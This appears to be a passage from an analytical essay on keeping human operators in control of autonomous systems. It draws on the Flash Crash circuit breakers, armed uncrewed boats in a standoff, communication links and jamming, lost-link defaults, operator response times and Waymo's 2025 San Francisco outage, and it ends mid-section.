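According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company started an automated program at 2.32 p.m. New York time to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when other traders bought and sold faster.

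By 2.45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had set it to act when a chain of automatic orders was about to push the price too far. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new opening price. The E-mini steadied when trading resumed and was almost back to its earlier level by 3.08 p.m.

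CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. CME has an interest in that explanation, but slides from the US securities regulator (SEC 2010) also date the rebound from the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

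The fund's program went on selling until 2.51 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Outside that one contract, the crash continued. In the share markets, firms that normally stand ready to buy had systems that paused automatically when they detected the sudden price moves, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* by SIFMA, a securities industry association. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. Unlike the exchange's pause, which stopped everyone in one market at once, the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while others kept selling.

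The causes are still in dispute. CME Group objected that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre treats the alleged manipulation as a possible case of behavioural hacking.

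The effect of later halts also depended on how much of the market they covered. On 24 August 2015, E-mini trading stopped from 9.25 to 9.30 a.m. after the price reached its daily limit. When the stock market opened, the largest S&P 500 fund was 5.2% below its previous close, and by 9.35 it was 7.8% below, according to an SEC (2015) staff note. By March 2020, the exchanges had common rules for halting the whole market. The law firm Sidley's guide, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), gives the triggers as falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The exchanges stopped trading four times that month, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

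### Why nobody can pause two armed forces

An exchange can pause trading because every trade in its market goes through its computers. When they stop matching orders, a trader who wants to keep selling cannot. Traders also accept the exchange's rules as a condition of using it, and regulators can punish those who break them.

Two armed forces share no such machine. Each controls its own weapons, which can fire without going through anyone else's computer. Scharre writes that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it cannot shut down the weapons itself.

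The two governments could arrange a pause themselves, but they would need to agree on what triggers it, how long it lasts and how to check that both boats have stopped. A camera can confirm that a boat is not moving but not that its weapons are off. If only one side honours the pause, its boat is exposed. A pause in market trading also draws in buyers who hope to profit from low prices, and their orders help to end the fall, but nobody outside a naval standoff has a similar reason to step in.

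One side can sometimes stop the escalation by pausing on its own. In the earlier runaway exchange, where each boat doubles the other's last move, the first boat can stop after it has drifted 10 metres and the second has answered with 20. The second boat then has no new move to answer, and 370 of the 400 metres remain. This works only if the second boat is reacting to movement and has no separate orders to advance.

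### Which deadlocks to leave to rules

An automatic rule is suitable for resolving a deadlock if both governments could accept losing under it, even when the rival knows the rule. The governments must also have been able to work out the right answer before the boats left port.

Two boats that meet in a narrow channel while in transit pass this test. The boat that yields loses a few minutes, and it makes no difference if the other could predict which would yield. Two uncrewed survey boats sent to map the same patch of seabed probably pass too, since the one that yields can return the next day.

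The boats in disputed water usually fail on the first point. Leaving may look like a concession, and a government's lawyers may worry that a record of withdrawals will count as acceptance of the rival's claim. A government could still accept these risks and decide beforehand that its boat should leave after six hours. The operator would then have no part in the encounter, but people would still have made the political judgement in advance.

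Other cases fail because the answer depends on later events. If ministers open talks on Tuesday morning, a withdrawal that made sense on Monday would undercut them. If a fishing boat breaks down between the two vessels, each side has to decide whether helping it counts as exercising authority over the water. A camera can detect the fishing boat, but competent lawyers could disagree about what the rescue would mean. In a case like that, the autonomous vessel should ask a person if it can reach one.

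## The communication link between weapon and operator

A boat that needs a human decision must first contact its operator. Suppose State A's boat detects that it is in a standoff with State B's boat, 400 metres away. Its software writes a short report with both boats' positions and the rule it was following, adds a picture if possible, and sends the report by radio. The operator reads it and chooses an order. Her computer attaches a code that proves the order is genuine, and the boat checks the code before carrying out the order. This exchange can fail if messages arrive late, the link carries too little information for her to understand the situation, contact is lost completely, or someone else sends the order.

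### How long a message takes

Near the coast, distance costs almost no time. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a request from 40 kilometres offshore arrives in about 0.13 milliseconds. But this kind of radio needs a nearly clear line of sight, and the curve of the Earth gets in the way. The range in kilometres is roughly

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a 4-metre mast on the boat and a station on a 100-metre hill, contact ends at about 49 kilometres.

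Further out, the boat needs a relay, usually a satellite. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at about 35,800 kilometres. The request and the reply each travel up to the satellite and back down, a total of at least 143,000 kilometres, which takes nearly half a second. Real links are slower because equipment along the way compresses, encrypts and forwards the data. Accounts of US Reaper drone flights usually put the delay at one to two seconds, which is why a crew near the runway with a direct radio link has traditionally handled take-off and landing.

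In a deadlock, the communication link usually accounts for a small part of the time budget, which is the sum of all delays between the start of the deadlock and the execution of a human decision. A two-second link delay hardly matters if the boats have sat still for an hour. It matters much more in a runaway exchange, where the rival may have moved again before the order arrives.

### Under water

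Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. Their field strength falls to about 37% of its value every 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. That distance is 2.5 centimetres at 100 megahertz and 2.5 metres at 10 kilohertz, a very low frequency of the kind navies use to reach submarines. Even at 10 kilohertz, a craft 25 metres down receives only about 1/22,000 of the field strength at the surface.

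Navies make up for the loss of radio signal in seawater with enormous transmitters on land, but these send data very slowly, and a small craft cannot carry one to reply. It might receive an order to withdraw but could not send a request for help. Sound travels much better than radio under water, but only at about 1,500 metres a second, so a question and answer over 30 kilometres would take 40 seconds. It also carries little data and can reveal the craft's position.

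For normal two-way communication, an underwater craft has to put an antenna above the surface, which also makes it easier to find. A stuck craft could come up at once to signal for help, but an operator who wants to reach it has to wait until it next checks for messages. If it comes up every 12 hours, an order waits six hours on average, and a ceasefire announced just after it dives will not reach it for nearly 12.

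### Too little bandwidth

A working link can still be too slow to show the operator what is happening. At 10 kilobits a second, a 200-byte text report takes 0.16 seconds to send, but a one-megabyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes. The link could not carry live video. The operator may therefore learn within a second that her boat is stuck, but wait about a quarter of an hour for a photograph that shows why.

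The software can send less data by cropping the picture or describing the scene in words, but the operator then decides from what the software selected, and that same software has just failed to settle the case. If the software left out a broken-down fishing boat because it classed the boat as irrelevant, the operator has no reason to ask about it.

Boats also share communication links. Leys noted that many uncrewed craft reporting at the same time could overload both the channels and the people reading the messages. He quoted a 2014 RAND study which suggested that planning routes on board would reduce the traffic. This leaves more capacity for requests for help, but a crisis could produce many requests at once. If 20 boats share a 2-megabit-per-second link equally, each needs 80 seconds to send a 1-megabyte photograph.

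### Jamming at close range

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer close to the receiver needs little power. The standoff has brought State B's boat within 400 metres of State A's boat, while State A's transmitter is 40 kilometres away on shore. State B's jammer is 100 times closer, so at equal power its signal reaches State A's boat 10,000 times stronger.

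The boat's request for help is harder to block than the operator's reply. Both boats are about 40 kilometres from the shore station, so their signals reach it at about the same strength. The operator could therefore receive the request but be unable to answer it. These figures assume simple antennas. A dish that points at a satellite picks up much less from the side, and radios that hop between frequencies are harder to jam, so better equipment can remove much of State B's advantage.

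The boat's software also needs a rule for when to treat silence as a lost link. The shore station commonly sends a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals. Suppose it sends one every 10 seconds and interference blocks one in ten at random. A boat that declares a lost link after three misses in a row will do so wrongly about eight times a day. Waiting for six misses cuts the false alarms to about one every four months and adds 30 seconds, a delay that a deadlocked boat can easily tolerate. Real interference comes in bursts, so both false alarm rates would be higher.

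### False orders

Anyone can transmit on a radio frequency, so the boat needs a way to verify that an order came from its operator. The usual method is a message authentication code. The boat and the shore station share a secret number, called a key. The shore computer calculates a code from the key and the order, then sends the code with the order. The boat repeats the calculation and obeys only if the results match. State B could still record a genuine order to withdraw and play it back the next day, so each order carries a number higher than the last, and the boat rejects any order that reuses a number.

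Authenticating an order adds very little time on most links. A 128-bit code and a 32-bit counter take 16 milliseconds to send at 10 kilobits a second, though they would take 3.2 seconds on a submarine broadcast at 50 bits a second. Managing the keys is harder. If the boat has the wrong key, it rejects genuine orders, and the operator may get no reply, just as she would if the link were jammed. If State B captures the boat, it may be able to extract the key, so each boat needs its own.

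Authentication does not protect against flaws in the software that receives the message. Leys cites Michal Klincewicz's argument that any software complex enough to tell targets apart in battle will contain weaknesses that hackers can use. Commanders could turn off the receiver to keep intruders out, but then the operator could not reach the weapon either.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the current edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 for dropping a 2012 reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official said at a briefing that the department had removed it for accuracy and because people had asked what "control" meant. Much of the requirement remains elsewhere in the directive, which still calls for cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms that match the harm an intruder could cause by interfering with the weapon.

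### What the boat does when nobody answers

Once the boat has declared a lost link, it follows its automatic default. Designers can choose from four basic defaults, and each gives the rival a different reason to jam the link.

| Default | What the boat does | Effect on the standoff | What State B gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stays in place with its weapons on safe | The deadlock continues until fuel runs low | State A cannot move its boat or use its gun |
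| Return | Leaves for port | The deadlock ends | The disputed water |
| Continue | Follows its ordinary rules, including the rule to fire back | The deadlock continues, and a stray shot can still start a fight | State A cannot change its boat's orders |
| Attack | Fires on the other boat | The standoff becomes a battle | Nothing, if it knows the default |

Returning to base when the link is lost is a sensible default for a survey drone, but in disputed water it lets State B force the boat to withdraw by jamming its communications. State B can discover this by jamming the boat once. Attacking is the only default that might deter jamming, and only if State B knows about it and believes the boat would do it. It is also by far the most dangerous default, because a fault as minor as a corroded antenna cable could cut the link and trigger an attack.

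Holding position with the weapons on safe seems the best of the four options for the first few hours. The boat can't receive an order to leave, but it does nothing new that State B could misread. Designers can add a time limit, so that the boat holds for six hours and then returns. State B would then have to jam the link for six hours to make the boat leave, which would give State A time to locate the jammer from its transmissions and send a crewed ship or a relay aircraft.

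The boat's owner can also misinterpret a loss of contact. Officers on State A's shore cannot immediately tell whether State B has jammed the boat's communications or sunk it, or whether the boat's radio has simply failed. If the radio has failed but the officers assume the worst and send warships, a technical fault will have caused accidental escalation. A signal to the rival that a boat has lost contact might reduce this risk, if both sides trusted it.

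### The Pentagon's clause on lost communications

The 2012 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

The clause was narrow. It still allowed a weapon to finish attacking a target that a person had chosen before the link failed, and it did not say whether the craft should hold, return or continue. It also did not apply to autonomous weapons, so it would not have covered either boat in autonomous mode.

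The January 2023 edition has no such clause, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. A drone built to pick its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would normally need that review. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2012 edition also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its standard categories.

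Under the 2023 directive, the exemption for an uncrewed boat's self-defence gun depends on the weapon being "operator-supervised", which means that operators must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even after a failure such as degraded communications. An operator cannot do this over a jammed link, so on a strict reading the gun would have to shut itself off when contact broke, or the boat would lose its exemption. The directive contains no explicit rule on this, and a navy that feared an attack on its boat would probably prefer a looser reading.

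### What jamming changed in Ukraine

The last part of an attack is the hardest to control by radio. As a drone dives, hills and buildings can block its pilot's signal, and the drone gets closer to any jammer protecting the target. Designers have responded by having onboard systems control this part of the flight.

Tan describes weapons that can continue an attack without a link to the operator. Early models of the US-made Switchblade 600 could keep chasing an operator's chosen target after the link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could then correct their course without a signal and detonate by themselves on impact. Both designs would have been compatible with the 2012 clause, because a person chose the target first.

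The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, appears to go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. This claim comes from Russia's enemy, and even if it is accurate, it does not show how often the V2U operates this way.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that most systems still stop short of this. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief found that full autonomy was rare in Ukraine and that most systems used partial autonomy to home in on a target, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions. Semafor reported in June that drones could increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cut them off, which may describe the next step or a small number of newer models. Either way, onboard guidance helps a drone carry out a decision that someone has already made, so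 better guidance does not help a deadlocked boat that lost contact before anyone had decided.

Remote control is still in use. According to The Cipher Brief, armed Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. Operators controlled them from safe locations, and the robots needed reloading every 48 hours. Holding a position is closer to the boats' task than a drone's dive is, although the robots were there to fight. The case suggests that a link can sometimes survive near the enemy for weeks, but one success is little evidence of how often such links fail.

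### A wargame with jammed vehicles

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) compared remote and autonomous control more directly. The RAND researchers adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to include remotely operated combat vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and vehicles with AI that helped them track their surroundings. They gave these vehicles strengths as well as weaknesses such as vulnerability to jamming. Participants played a baseline game and an AI game, each a ground battle between company-sized US and Russian forces, and discussed the vehicles as they played.

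Compared with both crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, the remotely operated vehicles in the game had clear disadvantages that the other side could easily exploit. Players used robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance, often explicitly as bait. Because reconnaissance and artillery were fairly limited in the game, the Russian side could stay where it was.

Two games are too few to show how large the disadvantage would be in a real battle. The researchers also wrote the jamming rules themselves, so the result depends partly on how effective they assumed jamming would be. Some disadvantage is still plausible, and it gives armies a reason to choose autonomy even where they would rather keep a person in control.

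Using vehicles as bait is more worrying in a standoff. A commander may be willing to lose an uncrewed boat if that makes the rival reveal its guns. But a rival that fires on the boat has fired the first shot, and its government may not accept that the boat was there only to draw fire.

### Submersibles that nobody can recall

Another of Leys's scenarios describes the worst result of a lost link. A US autonomous aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air defence system as hostile and attacks it first. The clash destroys both, along with the records that might have explained it, and a war begins in the South China Sea. The United States orders a few stealthy autonomous submersibles to patrol the area and sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. The two sides then destroy much of each other's satellite and command networks.

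Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. While the two governments negotiate, a submersible that cannot receive news of the ceasefire sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. US officials have to admit that they cannot recall the submersibles until they rebuild their satellite network, and China breaks off the talks.

Leys uses the scenario to illustrate the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat works only if it comes with a believable assurance that the harm will stop once the other side complies. Leys compares the submersibles to the Japanese soldiers who went on fighting after 1945 because they did not know, or did not believe, that the war was over. Japan could still make a believable peace because a few riflemen on remote islands could do little damage, but a submersible that can sink a cruiser would make such a peace much harder.

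The outcome of this invented scenario depends on the submersibles' default, which was to keep following their orders indefinitely after losing contact. If their orders had expired ten days after their last contact with headquarters, the cruiser would have survived and the talks could have gone on. But China could then have disarmed the submersibles by destroying the satellites and waiting ten days. The US Navy would have to accept either that an enemy could disable the weapon by cutting its link or that the US government could not stop it once the link was cut.

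### Where the link is weakest

Armed forces want autonomy most where they expect to lose contact with their weapons. These weapons are designed to work without a communication link, but a remote operator needs one to intervene. War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" as the US military prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments for the same reason. According to Leys, the programme aimed to develop groups of drones that find and attack targets together, with one operator nearby or no direct operator.

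A communication link can be reliable on average and still fail often during standoffs. Suppose State A's link works perfectly on ordinary patrols, which take up 99% of the boat's hours. The other 1% are standoffs, and State B jams the link for half of that time. The link then works 99.5% of the time overall, but it is down for half of the hours in which the boat might need an operator's help.

A War on the Rocks article argues that human judgement belongs before launch, when a commander authorises the use of force, and that the term "loop" falsely implies constant oversight afterwards. This works for questions that a commander can foresee. She can also decide in advance whether the boat should hold or leave if it gets stuck and nobody answers, provided that she accepts the consequences before she knows what the boat will find. A surprise like the broken-down fishing boat would still need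 a decision at the time, which no operator could make if State B were jamming the link.

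## How long an operator needs

A working link can deliver a stuck boat's request in well under a second, yet the order may take many minutes to come back. The time budget has seven terms:

T = recognise + send + queue + understand + authorise + command + carry out

The time an operator needs is the sum of these terms, so shortening one saves at most the time it took. Nobody is known to have published these times for a standoff between armed boats. The available measurements come from driverless cars, drones and simulated robots, so they give rough estimates for only some of the terms.

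### From the stall to the order

The boat's software first has to detect that the boat is stuck. A boat may stop for a few seconds just to let a ferry pass, so the software needs a threshold for how long a stop must last before it alerts the operator. A short threshold causes false alarms, and a long one adds directly to the delay. California's rules count a driverless taxi's stop as a "stoppage event" after 120 seconds if the car cannot proceed without outside help, though that threshold is for reporting stops, not for calling an operator. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) told the state's regulator that, even afterwards, it sometimes takes an expert review to be sure that a car needed help.

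Sending the request and the command takes little time on a good link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a survey of driverless vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo wrote to the senator that its delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad, but that the whole exchange from request to answer usually takes "a matter of seconds". People therefore account for most of the delay, even in a quick exchange.

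The request may also have to wait for a free person. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that sometimes needed help from hospital staff. With two robots and staff who were busy only about 47% of the time, the average wait was 1.86 or 2.80 minutes, depending on how the software assigned jobs. Under the method with the 1.86-minute wait, adding the robots raised the share of late jobs by 0.37 percentage points, because they needed human support and this caused queues.

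An operator who understands the scene may still lack the authority to order a withdrawal from water her government claims. She might have to call a commander, who might have to call a minister. Getting approval could easily be the longest part of the delay, and no public measurement of it is known. Navies can shorten it by making decisions in advance. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how ships with the Aegis air defence system do this. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares "packages" of automated behaviour, which the captain can activate. A similar package for a patrol boat could let the duty operator order a short withdrawal without asking anyone, though it would not help in a case the board had not foreseen.

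The table puts the terms together for one imaginary request.

| Term | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the deadlock | 120 s | Reporting threshold for stopped robotaxis |
| Send the request | 1 s | Short text over a satellite link (assumed) |
| Wait for a free operator | 112 s | Simulated hospital robots |
| Understand the scene | 30 s | Research on drivers |
| Obtain authority | Unknown | No measurement |
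| Send the command | 1 s | Short text over a satellite link (assumed) |
| Carry it out | 200 s | A boat moving 1 km at 5 metres a second |

Excluding the time needed to get permission, the total is 464 seconds, or nearly eight minutes, and the link accounts for only two seconds of it. If the operator needs an hour to get permission, that hour makes up most of the delay.

### What studies of drivers measure

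Most research on how quickly people take back control is about cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then alert the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

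Takeover time ends at the driver's first conscious input, usually a small turn of the wheel or a press on the brake. By then the driver has started to act but may not yet understand what is happening on the road. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a finding that drivers were most aware of their surroundings when the warning came 16 to 30 seconds ahead, roughly six to eleven times the average takeover time.

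A remote operator has less information than a driver, who can look up and see the road. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people need 7 to 12 seconds of viewing to reconstruct the layout of traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds. A naval operator would also have to work out what another state's boat was doing there, so these times are probably a minimum for her. But she would be trained for the job, and two boats that have been still for an hour are in no immediate danger of colliding.

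Two other findings in the review seem likely to hold at sea. Some people take far longer than average to take over, so a navy that planned around the average would leave its slower operators short of time. Drivers also did worse when they had much more warning than they needed, and one study found that they could mistake an early request for a false alarm. Operators might similarly come to ignore a boat's requests if it sent one at every minor uncertainty.

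The exact numbers are less likely to carry over, because they vary even between types of driving study. From 1,143 cases reported by four car manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the analysis of 520 cases. They warn that times measured in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars.

### How many boats one person can supervise

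Giving every boat its own operator would remove the queue, along with much of the saving in staff that makes uncrewed boats attractive. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise. The simplest formula is

FO = AT / IT

where AT is the average time between the interactions that each machine needs, and IT is the average length of an interaction. If each boat needs help once an hour and each request takes three minutes, one operator can handle 60/3 = 20 boats, provided that she never takes a break and the requests never overlap.

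*FleetScape* (2026) used this formula to choose fleet sizes for a study of people supervising drones. In pilot tests, taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to grasp the situation, and replanning a route took about 51 seconds. Each drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average. About half of these interactions were take-offs after charging, which took the operator only 5 seconds each, so the formula gives a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

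A later version of the formula counts the time that machines spend waiting for attention:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Here NT is how long a machine can be left alone and WT is its average wait. The extra 1 is the machine the operator is dealing with. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) includes the same 1 in its rule for how many robot arms keep one person busy. For the boats, NT is 57 minutes, so with no waiting, 57/3 + 1 gives 20 boats, as before. If each request waits three minutes, 57/6 + 1 gives about 10, so a wait as long as the interaction itself nearly halves the fleet one person can supervise.

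Experiments also suggest a limit. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises work on fan-out by Olsen and Wood, who had people direct simulated robots in a search task and found diminishing returns after about eight robots. They expected the limit to depend heavily on the task. Driverless taxi fleets could provide evidence on a much larger scale, but all seven companies surveyed by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, which outsiders would need to know to calculate fan-out.

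### Eight standoffs at once

Fan-out is an average, and an operator who copes easily on average can still have a long queue when several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that one person helping ten robots would be busy only 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warned that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

Suppose one operator is responsible for eight boats, and each sends her one request for help a day. If each request takes her three minutes, she is busy for 24 minutes a day, or less than 2% of the time. Then a political crisis breaks out, State B sends boats to all eight positions, and eight standoffs reach her at once. She settles them one at a time, so the first boat waits 3 minutes for an answer and the last waits 24. The mean wait is 13.5 minutes.

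If n requests arrive together and each takes s minutes, one operator settles the last after ns minutes, and the mean wait for a decision is s(n + 1)/2 minutes. A second operator would cut the longest wait to 12 minutes and the mean to 7.5, but would have almost nothing to do on ordinary days.

The order in which the operator takes the cases also matters. If one of the eight takes 20 minutes and she starts with it, the mean rises to 30.5 minutes. If she leaves it until last, the mean is about 15.6 minutes. She can choose the better order only if she can tell which case is hard before opening it, and that case may also be the most dangerous one to leave.

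*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) studied robots that can decide not to join the queue for an operator, weighing the wait against the risk of carrying on without help. The eighth boat would wait 21 minutes before anyone looked at its case, so it could follow its automatic default instead of queuing. This is reasonable if the default is to hold with weapons on safe, but not if it is to attack.

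State B could also create the queue on purpose. Eight cheap boats arriving within the same minute would occupy State A's operator for 24 minutes without any jamming, and State B could use that time to take another action that she would need to respond to.

### The San Francisco power cut

A civilian fleet has already faced a surge in requests to its remote operators. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

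According to the company's filing to its regulator, some lights were out by noon, and the cars managed without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that not all the stops were at dark lights and that some had ordinary causes such as traffic, so the total overstates how often cars waited for an answer.

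The normal staffing level helps to explain the backlog. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That works when requests are rare and take seconds to handle. If 700 cars sent requests at once and each request took one of the 70 assistants 30 seconds, the last car would get its answer after five minutes, and might have to send another request at the next dark traffic light. The wait could be longer in practice, because assistants may handle only the types of request they are certified for.

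A mobile network failure may have contributed to the slow responses, along with overload. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that the company called its system overwhelmed, but also that the cars lost contact when the network failed. In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow responses to the number of requests and does not mention a network failure. CBS News counted 63 cars stopped in junctions awaiting commands. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that people had to move "more than 60" cars by hand, and these may be the same cars.

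Communication between the city and the company was slow too. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). The chief executive replied at 8.24 p.m. that all the locations were clear. She said her teams had cleared them before 7 p.m. and had been supposed to tell him, so the news reached him at least an hour and 24 minutes after the work was done.

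Waymo has since changed the system so that staff can mark a whole region as having no power, and cars there no longer need confirmation at each dark traffic light. A naval operator with eight standoffs could similarly order every boat to put its weapons on safe and hold, which would take three minutes instead of 24. She would then have time to look at each case, but a mistaken order would affect all eight. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wanted regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

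The default also affects what happens when requests back up. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. The Waymo cars that waited in junctions blocked other traffic, including other Waymo cars. Stanford CIS noted that clearing such a jam may mean freeing certain cars before others, which is difficult when remote staff treat each car separately. Naval standoffs can be linked in the same way. If the operator withdraws one boat, its opponent is free to join a neighbouring standoff, so the quickest order in which to resolve the standoffs may not be the safest.

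### Too many targets, too little time

In Ukraine, the pressure on human reviewers comes from a steady volume of targets. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reported that the Avengers AI platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets and allocate the weapons. The article warned that exhausted staff may approve recommendations they cannot properly check.

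At that rate, a new target appears about every 50 seconds, day and night. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking every target would take 600 hours a week, or 15 people working 40 hours each. A large army could find 15 people, so the total alone does not show that review has failed. Review is more likely to fail when targets arrive in bursts, or when each check needs an experienced officer. The article raises a plausible risk but does not measure how often reviewers approve targets without checking them.

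Some decisions leave no time for review. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could cost lives. The Phalanx gun on US warships has an automatic mode for the same reason. Leys pointed out that waiting for a crew member's approval could be fatal to the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 2 kilometres in less than seven seconds. An average driver would have touched the wheel in that time, but a remote operator might still be working out what was on her screen.

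The hypothetical eight-minute budget would therefore be useless for missile defence, but it could be adequate for two boats that have been sitting still for hours. Phalanx's crew can also decide in advance how it should respond, since they will almost always want to stop an incoming missile. A deadlocked boat needs an operator because nobody has decided beforehand what it should do. But the standoff can become an attack within seconds if the rival boat fires, so a navy has to give its boat self-defence rules that work without the operator and leave all slower decisions to her.

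### When both sides have an operator

State B's boat may also need orders from a person, which changes the expected wait. Suppose each side's total response time is independent of the other's and exponentially distributed with mean m. The chance of a response in the next minute is then the same however long the operator has already taken.

If either boat's withdrawal is enough to end the standoff, it lasts until the faster response. Each side responds at a rate of 1/m, so together they respond at 2/m, and the expected wait is m/2. If both must act, for example because the governments will accept only a joint withdrawal, the standoff lasts until the slower response. The faster response still takes m/2 on average. The other side then needs a further m on average, because in this model the time it has already spent doesn't affect the time remaining, so the total expected wait is 1.5m.

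If operators take eight minutes on average to respond, the expected wait is four minutes when one withdrawal is enough to end the standoff and 12 minutes when both sides must act. After 16 minutes, about 2% of standoffs that need only one withdrawal would still be unresolved, compared with about 25% of those that need both sides to act.

Both boats may leave even when one withdrawal would be enough. If each operator needs two minutes to notice that the other boat is leaving, the chance that the slower operator also orders a withdrawal within those two minutes is 1 − e^(−2/8), or about 22%. Each government would then have given up the water to a rival that was also leaving.

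Real response times have a minimum, since a boat takes time to move, and they are unlikely to be independent. A crisis that overloads State A's operator with requests probably overloads State B's too. If the two delays always matched exactly, the expected wait would be eight minutes whether one boat had to move or both did. An operator who believes her rival is about to withdraw also has a reason to delay her own answer. If both operators think this way, the mean response time gets longer, and neither a faster link nor extra staff would shorten it.

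## How well people judge when asked to override

An operator who has received a boat's request for help can still give the wrong order, so a fallback is worth its delay only if she decides better than the automatic default would. Suppose the default is wrong in a share p of standoffs. She corrects a wrong default with probability c, and she replaces a right one with something worse with probability s. The share of standoffs that end in the wrong decision is then

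p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s

which is lower than p only if pc is greater than (1 − p)s. Suppose that holding with weapons on safe is wrong one time in ten. An operator who corrects 60% of the wrong cases and spoils 5% of the right ones cuts the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. If she spoils 10% of the right ones, the rate rises to 13%, and State A would have done better to leave the boat alone. The formula counts all errors equally, although an attack ordered by mistake does far more harm than a hold that lasts too long.

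There are no known measurements of c or s for standoffs between armed boats. The closest evidence comes from crews who supervised air defences and from a Soviet officer who received a false warning of nuclear attack.

### Why supervisors miss errors

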